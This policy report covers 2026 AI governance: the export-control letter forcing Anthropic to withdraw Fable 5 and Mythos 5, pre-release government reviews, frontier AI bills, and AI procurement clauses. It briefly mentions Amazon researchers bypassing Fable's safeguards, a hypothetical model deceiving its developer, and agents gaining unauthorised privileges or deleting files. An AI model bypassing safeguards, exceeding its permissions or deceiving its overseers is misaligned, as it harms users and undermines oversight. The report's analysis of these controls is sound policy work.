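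The industry's main argument for preemption is that companies should not have to follow dozens of different laws. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the savings estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The argument is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because New York copied California's thresholds and much of its text. A company that complies with the stricter state on each point can largely satisfy both.

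Wiener argues that the federal government cannot reasonably refuse to regulate AI and also tell the states not to. Newsom and Bonta both want federal rules, but Bonta has opposed every attempt to stop states from making their own.

Federal preemption of state AI laws became less likely in November 2026, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may now move faster than Congress. The leading House bill originally barred new state duties on developers in the areas SB 53 covers, but it would now let states, including California and New York, keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. If it passes, courts might have to decide which law is more protective when a state requires faster incident reports and the federal law requires more thorough audits.

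## US export controls and government access to models before release

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw its two most capable models from all customers worldwide. The department relied on its export-control powers. No Act of Congress requires an AI developer to get permission before releasing a model, and President Trump had signed an executive order ten days earlier that disclaimed any such requirement.

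### The June executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework around it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News.

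Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government would therefore get access before the selected customers who usually try a model first. Press reports often inaccurately describe this as access 30 days before public release.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Just Security pointed out that Trump would have needed a statute to impose either. But this limit applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's export-control powers. The letter to Anthropic therefore did not breach the order, although it fitted poorly with the word "voluntary".

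### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The US government and AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

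On the Friday after the launch, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. In it, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He also threatened criminal charges, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports. A wilful breach of export control law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

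The events that led to the letter are much less certain. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that an unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

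Anthropic described the finding as minor in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

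The government has not published the evidence that would settle this. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's testing center, CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce could still have judged them too weak for a model this capable, but it has not explained its reasoning.

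### How using a model became an "export"

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally publishes rules and lists of controlled items, which exporters have to check. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice, effective at once, that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

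Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export even if it happens inside the United States. If Larkfield gives a copy of a controlled model's weights to a Canadian engineer in its California office, and the engineer is not a permanent US resident, Larkfield has made a "deemed export" to Canada.

Export controls apply more clearly to a model's weights than to its remote use. Someone in Toronto who asks Fable a question receives the answer but not the weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce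 already had that power.

Commerce could argue that access gives away the technology indirectly, because a foreign laboratory can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished product, yet the regulations do not treat sharing the finished product with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

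Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised the possibility that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That theory could cover a working exploit that Fable wrote for a user in Russia. But it is a poor basis for restricting the models as a whole, as Lutnick's letter did, because that also blocks harmless requests, such as a user in Toronto asking for a recipe.

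Lutnick's stated grounds were narrower than his order. One rule he cited concerns military intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the licence requirement also applied to Canadians and Britons. The other lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members asked him whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same part of the Act requires (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

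Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible before the letter became public. The Harvard essay, which discusses the published text, calls the authority "novel and uncertain". The later judgement looks right, because the government has a strong claim to control who receives a model's weights but only a weak claim to control who may query it.

Even with a secure legal basis, export controls would be an odd tool for AI safety. They are meant to keep a capability from foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A company that verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans without changing its safeguards. Export control law would also offer no obvious ground for acting against a model that encouraged suicide or deceived its developer.

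### What Anthropic could have appealed

Anthropic could have applied for a licence, and the State, Defense and Energy departments would normally have reviewed the application. Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need those departments' formal approval. Anthropic could also have appealed under the export regulations, but such appeals go to Kessler, and his superior had signed the letter. The restriction would have stayed in force during the appeal unless Kessler suspended it.

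A company that thinks an agency has acted arbitrarily normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that law. Anthropic, which complied and negotiated instead of suing, would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. It had a respectable argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but its newest products would probably have stayed off the market while a judge considered the case.

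The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the directive. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on whether using a model is an export, so Commerce can make the same claim again.

### What Anthropic agreed to

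In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick let listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. He wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). A third letter, on June 30, ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

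By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests than before.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government. It would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so officials could test both before broad release. It would also notify them quickly of significant ways around its safeguards, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government. Neither side has said which of these promises, if any, Lutnick required before lifting the controls.

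The commitments are voluntary, like those made in Seoul. But Lutnick had just shown that he could take a model off the market within hours, so Anthropic has much more reason to keep its commitments than Google had to publish a safety report on time.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for late June, but two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to start with a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source, reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI confirmed the request on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved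 about 20 companies to participate.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. It had agreed to a limited preview because it thought that was the quickest way to a broad release.

CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

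Accounts differ on whether the government gave permission. A source told Axios that OpenAI had received a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

### Whether this is licensing in practice

The official was correct about the law, since OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 without breaking any rule. But Commerce had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, and nobody outside the government knew what might prompt another letter.

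*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because the executive now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may use it. The center is a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes Trump, but people who usually want less regulation agree with it on this point. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has used similar words.

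The best evidence that the process is hardly voluntary came from Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. In July Representative Ami Bera asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward if the process was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. He was presenting export controls as the consequence of staying out of the process.

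However, a real licensing system would require every developer of a covered model to apply, but Commerce is known to have restricted only one company's models, for 18 days. It says it acted on a specific risk. The government could also fairly say that it had no better power available when it learned of a flaw it considered dangerous. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

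But for GPT-5.6, the arrangement worked much like a licence. OpenAI waited, changed its product and launched once officials were satisfied. It is harder to tell how later models have fared, because neither the government nor a company has to publish the result of a review or even confirm that one took place. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review in September, and Altman called the process "productive".

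### What a statute would have to supply

A company applying for a licence can usually read the conditions, but the June 12 letter contained none that Anthropic could meet to get its models back. In their letter of June 18, the four House members (two Democrats and two Republicans) asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the restriction, who would decide, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. These reports and the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic led some observers to suspect that the administration was singling the company out, a suspicion outsiders could have checked against published criteria.

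A statute could also require the government to give its reasons, at least to the company, and let a court review them quickly. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the flaw when it had to switch Fable off. A judge can examine classified evidence in private, so a court could review the reasons even if the flaw had to stay secret.

The framework that agencies finished in August has made the process more regular but no more open. Officials briefed a handful of companies on the framework and said they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies that were not briefed may stay out because they do not know what taking part involves.

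The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November.

Semafor's *View* defends some of this secrecy. It argues that the reviews mainly give the government early notice of what new models can do, including in cyberattacks, which the government would want to keep private anyway. It adds that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there is little to hide. Protecting information about capabilities is a good reason to classify the tests, as the June order does, but it does not explain why the public cannot know which models need review, how long a review lasts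 or what happens to a company that declines.

### What Congress has proposed

Members of both parties objected to how Commerce had acted. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

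Congress had begun work on a law for frontier AI models before the letter. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft covering most of federal AI policy. They later split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23.

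That bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers' duties to publish information, manage severe risks, report incidents and undergo audits would depend on their size.

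Two stricter proposals followed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares both with a revised FRONTIER Act.

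Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| | Who can stop a model | When | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | When there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" (July text) | Stronger state laws survive (revised text) | Introduced in the House |
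| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, by withholding approval | Stronger state laws survive | Proposed by a Democratic senator |
| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | When a model is dangerous | Stronger state laws survive | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's bill | A court, at the government's request | When the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some; Anthropic has promised to rewrite this part | Circulated privately, then leaked |

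In the Fable case, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably not have let Lutnick act if Anthropic's account is right, because he could hardly have called the flaw an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's bill, he would also have had to convince a judge first. That requirement would have protected the company in June, but it could delay action by days in a real emergency.

Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed approval before June 9. The government had helped test the safeguards by then and might well have approved the model. If it had, Amazon's finding would have raised the question of what officials need to show before they withdraw an approval.

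The proposals also differ on who should do the testing. The FRONTIER Act relies on government-licensed outside organisations, while evaluators under Anthropic's bill would need no licence. Having no licence requirement would let more organisations do the work, but a developer might be able to choose a lenient evaluator. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would work for the government, which would reduce that risk and let them see models that a company uses internally and never releases. The government would have to find and pay the staff, and most of the draft Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

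None of the three congressional proposals would override stronger state laws, now that Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Her revised bill also sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer. Developers would have to disclose their risks and submit to audits, and the government could block a model if the risk were severe enough, but below that threshold no federal rule would specify how safe a model has to be.

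Narrower bills are also pending. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down. In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been working on a bill about catastrophic risk. The Senate Commerce Committee planned to vote on AI bills in the summer but postponed the vote until September because its members could not agree, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*.

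Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. No frontier AI bill had become law by December 4. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The Democrats who will control the new Congress may prefer the stricter proposals, but they would need either a two-thirds majority in both houses or the signature of Trump, who in September dismissed the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax".

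## Safety conditions in public contracts

Any government can refuse to buy an AI model it considers unsafe. In public procurement (the buying of goods and services by public bodies), it can also put safety conditions in the contract, and a company that signs is legally bound by them. This requires no new legislation and applies to foreign companies as well as domestic ones.

A public buyer has less freedom than a private one. Procurement law limits which bidders the buyer may reject, which criteria it may score and what it may demand, mainly to stop officials from favouring particular firms. The same rules keep a government from using a contract to regulate everything a supplier does.

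### Who may bid, and how buyers score safety

Under the Procurement Act 2023, a British department buying an AI assistant to draft replies to letters about benefits can set conditions that every bidder must meet. Each condition must be a "proportionate means" of making sure that suppliers have the legal and financial capacity or the technical ability to do the work. The department may ask for evidence that is "verifiable by a person other than the supplier", so it can reject test results that nobody outside the bidding company could check.

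The department then scores the bids against published criteria, which must be "sufficiently clear, measurable and specific". A criterion such as "responsible AI" would invite a legal challenge from a losing bidder. The department could much more easily defend a criterion that measures how often attempts to extract claimants' personal data from the model fail.

The weight given to safety in scoring bids matters as much as the wording of the safety conditions. If safety carries 20 marks out of 100 and price carries 40, a bidder that earns only half the safety marks can make up the lost 10 with a lower price. The Act lets the department prevent this by announcing in advance that it will reject any bid below a certain safety score. But the department cannot mark Larkfield down for being American, because Britain and the United States have opened much of their public procurement to each other's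 companies by treaty.

British guidance leaves most of these choices to the buyer. A Cabinet Office policy note suggests that departments ask bidders whether they will use AI to deliver a service. In September 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added a toolkit with nine categories of AI risk. Mondaq describes the toolkit as practical help for bodies that design, buy or deploy AI. Departments are not legally required to follow it.

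American agencies work under firmer instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) says the government "must communicate clear and specific requirements" to suppliers. A companion memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, such as a system that affects people's access to public services. According to Federal Budget IQ's *White House shifts AI policy direction*, agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, keep humans in charge of it and stop using it if it does not comply. To carry out these duties, an agency usually needs information that only the supplier has, and it can demand that information in the contract.

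### What the clauses require

The EU has model contract clauses for public purchases of AI, which a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission revised in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for the rest. A supplier that accepts the full version has to run a risk management system, document how the AI works, make human oversight possible, correct faults and submit to audits. The main contract covers payment and liability. No buyer has to use the clauses, but they have become more useful since the digital omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to December 2027. Until then, a city buying recruitment software can use its contract to impose much of what the law does not yet require.

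The most detailed American terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for agencies across the federal government. After two drafts, it issued a clause on large language models on September 28, 2026, effective October 19. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model.

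#### Testing

Under the GSA clause, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. AISI has no comparable right. But the government can test only the product it has bought, usually after the public release, and these tests would not by themselves reveal what the developer found in its own laboratory. The first draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also let the government request documentation, but only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so Larkfield would have had nothing to hand over if it had never written up the test in which its model helped plan a cyberattack.

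#### Changes to the model

A supplier must tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its answers more biased or degrades its performance. Developers often update a model without changing its name, so a customer might not otherwise notice. But the notice can arrive after the change, so an agency may already have used the weaker version for several days. The March draft had asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a major new version for 30 days before withdrawing the old one.

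#### Incidents

The supplier has 72 hours to report a security incident that "may affect the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of Government Data", and must then send daily updates until it has resolved the problem. This probably covers an agent deleting an agency's case files, but probably not OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, unless that also put government data at risk.

Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) advises buyers and sellers to consider whether the definition of "incident" should include an agent gaining privileges it was not given or behaving in a misaligned way. A public buyer could already add this to its own contracts.

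The supplier must also report a material violation of the clause itself within 72 hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Because this duty depends on actual knowledge, a supplier that does not look for violations has less to report.

#### Oversight and suspension

The model must come with "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". An AI agent must summarize the steps it records, which would help investigators reconstruct a failure. However, the supplier does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

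The clause's strongest provision is that "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". An earlier draft had tied suspension to performance problems. Under the final wording, an agency can suspend use without proving a breach or waiting for a court. This avoids the question of who has the authority to decide, on which the complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro failed. The suspension affects only the government's own use, and other customers can continue to use the model.

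#### The developer behind the supplier

Agencies often buy AI from a contractor that builds a service on another company's model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that the contractor is responsible for meeting the clause even if it does not control the model. The contractor must pass the relevant terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued over the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

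That makes sense for protecting data but works badly for safety, because the developer trains the model and knows how it behaved in testing. If a contractor runs a downloaded copy of Larkfield's model on its own servers, Larkfield may never handle government data and may have no obligations to the government.

### Termination, damages and debarment

For a British contract worth more than £5 million, the buyer normally has to set at least three performance indicators, one of which could concern safety, and publish an assessment against them every year. If a breach leads to termination, damages or a settlement, the buyer generally has to publish that within 30 days. Larkfield's other customers would then learn of a failure that a private buyer might not have disclosed.

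Damages are a weak deterrent because they compensate only the buyer. If Larkfield's assistant failed, the department could recover the cost of replacing it, but not compensation for harm the same model did elsewhere. The department also could not rely on a huge penalty for a late safety report, because English courts do not enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest. Under the GSA clause, if the government ends a contract for cause, it can recover the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

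Under the US False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly misleads the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows about the deception can bring the case and keep part of the money recovered. The misleading statement has to be important to the decision to pay, so an agency that wants this protection should make clear that the test report is a condition of payment.

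Debarment is a formal decision that public buyers must, or may, exclude a supplier from contracts. In Britain a minister investigates, gives the supplier a report and can then add its name to a published list. Exclusion is mandatory on some grounds, such as certain serious crimes. On other grounds, such as professional misconduct or a serious breach of an earlier public contract, each buyer decides whether to exclude the supplier.

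None of the grounds mentions AI safety, but professional misconduct can include a serious breach of ethical standards that apply to the supplier, even if they are not mandatory. A minister could argue that the Seoul commitments are such standards. The argument is untested, and the loose wording of the commitments would make it hard to win. The problem must also be continuing or likely to recur, so Larkfield could avoid being listed by showing that it had changed its staff or procedures. Before its name went on the list, it would have at least eight working days to ask a court to suspend the decision.

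Ministers have found the power to debar suppliers slow to use. In February 2025 they opened debarment investigations into seven organisations connected with the Grenfell Tower fire, in which 72 people died, but soon paused them to avoid prejudicing the criminal investigation. In the United States, debarment usually lasts up to three years and applies across the federal government. Officials there may use it only to protect the government from an unreliable supplier, not as a punishment.

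### The link to the contract

The main legal limit on all these conditions is that they must concern what the government is buying. In Britain, award criteria must "relate to the subject-matter of the contract". The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance assessing competitive tenders* stresses that this rule also applies to social and environmental criteria. EU law has the same rule, and the preamble to its main procurement directive says it excludes conditions about "general corporate policy".

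Safety frameworks are general corporate policies, so a European city probably could not reject Larkfield for lacking one that covers all its models. It could require Larkfield to carry out particular tests on the model the city is buying. British law defines a contract's subject-matter broadly enough to include "any aspect of" a product's production, and training is how a developer produces a model. A department could therefore reasonably ask how Larkfield trained the model and protected it during development, but not demand that Larkfield pause work on the next one.

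In the United States, the limit comes from a 1949 statute that lets the president set policies for an "economical and efficient system" of procurement. Presidents have used it for wider aims, including fighting inflation. In 1979 a federal appeals court let President Carter deny large contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price guidelines, because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the guidelines and economical buying.

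President Biden tested the limit in September 2021 with an order that led agencies to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees. His lawyers argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so the government would get its work done faster and more cheaply. A federal judge in Georgia blocked the requirement nationwide that December. In August 2022 the regional appeals court agreed that the requirement probably exceeded the president's power, but narrowed the block to the states and the trade association that had sued. Two other appeals courts also ruled against the mandate. The judges' main concern was that the same efficiency argument could justify almost any rule about workers' health, such as a requirement to lose weight.

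A fourth appeals court disagreed and upheld the vaccine mandate in 2023, but it withdrew its ruling because Biden had ended the requirement. The Supreme Court never decided the question. The cases still show which AI conditions would be vulnerable in court. An agency that requires tests of the model it is buying can justify them by the harm a failure would do in its own systems. A president who told every contractor to stop training models above a certain size would be regulating an industry, as Biden had tried to do with vaccination.

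The limit is less strict in practice for frontier AI. A vaccine requirement covers particular workers, but a developer usually trains one model and sells it to everyone. If an agency lawfully insists on safer training for the model it buys, Larkfield will probably find it cheaper to give all its customers the safer model than to train two. However, it could still meet many conditions with a filter or special settings for government users, which wouldn't benefit anyone else.

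### Buying "unbiased" models

Public contracts reflect the buyer's policy, and the Trump administration's main concern has been political bias. In July 2025 the president signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implemented the order, so that agencies would buy language models "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas". Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their procurement policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

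GSA's draft that month required suppliers to make commercial efforts to keep models from favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". Its June draft dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but kept the principle. The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first. The sentence that allows the government to test for safety still allows it to test for "unsolicited ideological content" as well.

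The March draft could also have made models less safe. It gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Many safeguards are discretionary policies, including a developer's rule that its model will not help with certain cyberattacks. The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over similar terms. By June, GSA had replaced the broad licence with one limited to the purposes of each contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

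A contract condition is also easy to reverse, and a new government can remove safety terms as quickly as its predecessor introduced them. OMB's 2025 memorandum on buying AI replaced one that the Biden administration had issued six months earlier. The memorandum on unbiased AI is due to lapse on December 11, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. GSA's clause is a "deviation" from its regulations, and the agency can rescind it without asking Congress.

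### How much a contract is worth to the supplier

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's annualised revenue was then about $10 billion, so the contract would have provided 2% of it if the Pentagon had spent the full amount in one year. By the end of November 2026 annualised revenue was about $50 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal, and the same sum would have provided 0.4%. Measured by share of revenue, the Pentagon's leverage fell by four fifths in less than 18 months because OpenAI grew.

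Meeting a safety condition can cost a company more than the contract is worth. Suppose OpenAI had to delay a new model for two months to satisfy a buyer, and the model would have raised its revenue by 5%. The delay would cost about $417 million, more than twice the contract's ceiling. A government would have to spend $5 billion a year, equal to the ceilings of 25 such contracts, to account for a tenth of OpenAI's revenue.

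Withholding payment gives an agency little leverage when a contract is worth almost nothing to the supplier in cash. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. Under GSA's later cap, the supplier of a $1 order would owe at most 25 cents towards the cost of removing its system.

These figures understate what a company could lose. It offered its product for a dollar because it wanted government customers, and a public finding that its model is unsafe could put off banks and hospitals that spend far more. This argument is more persuasive when the buyer gives a technical reason for its decision than when customers think the decision was political, in which case some may even admire the company for refusing the buyer's terms.

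Security clearance gives the government further leverage over suppliers. To do classified work, a company needs cleared staff and approved computer systems, which take a long time to arrange. If the government withdrew a supplier's approval, the supplier would lose future contracts as well as the current one, and a competitor would take its place. This matters most to companies that have made defence a large part of their plans.

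Common standards can extend a buyer's influence beyond its own spending. In 1993 President Clinton told federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for saving electricity. Manufacturers did not want separate product lines for the government, and the label soon became common on machines sold to the public. An AI test could spread the same way if many buyers asked for it. It would have to be cheap to pass, as the energy standard was, because a company will not withhold a profitable model from the public to win a label.

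Joint buying pools government spending. GSA can add its clause to many existing supply contracts through a mass modification, so a developer faces one large customer instead of dozens of small ones. European governments could do something similar by adopting the same model clauses and refusing to negotiate separately.

The drafting of the GSA clause suggests that even a large buyer has limited leverage. The American government is one of the largest buyers in the world, yet between March and September it narrowed the clause, capped the supplier's liability and softened several duties after industry objected. Britain has less leverage, because a buyer that fears losing a supplier cannot convincingly threaten to leave. A House of Commons committee warned in July that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford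 researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

### Whether buyers use and enforce the clauses

There is little evidence yet on how AI clauses work in practice. GSA's had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December. Hickok (2026) criticises OMB's memorandum on unbiased AI for letting suppliers evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of contracts that agencies had already signed. If she is right, an agency could follow the memorandum fully and still learn little about the model it uses.

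Nari Johnson, Elise Silva and colleagues interviewed employees of seven American cities and found that the cities often acquired AI outside the usual competitive process, for example through small purchases or free trials. If nobody negotiates a contract, the city has no opportunity to include safety clauses.

In Britain, outsiders have struggled even to find out where departments use AI. The Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government's register of algorithmic tools had only 33 entries in January 2025. The Procurement Act should make checking easier, because buyers must publish most contracts worth more than £5 million. An auditor could read those contracts, count how many require safety tests and ask each department for the results.

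### Britain's memoranda with AI companies

The British government has arranged much of its cooperation with AI companies through memoranda of understanding instead of contracts. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records agreements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic. These agreements combine plans for using AI in public services with research and, in some cases, safety work.

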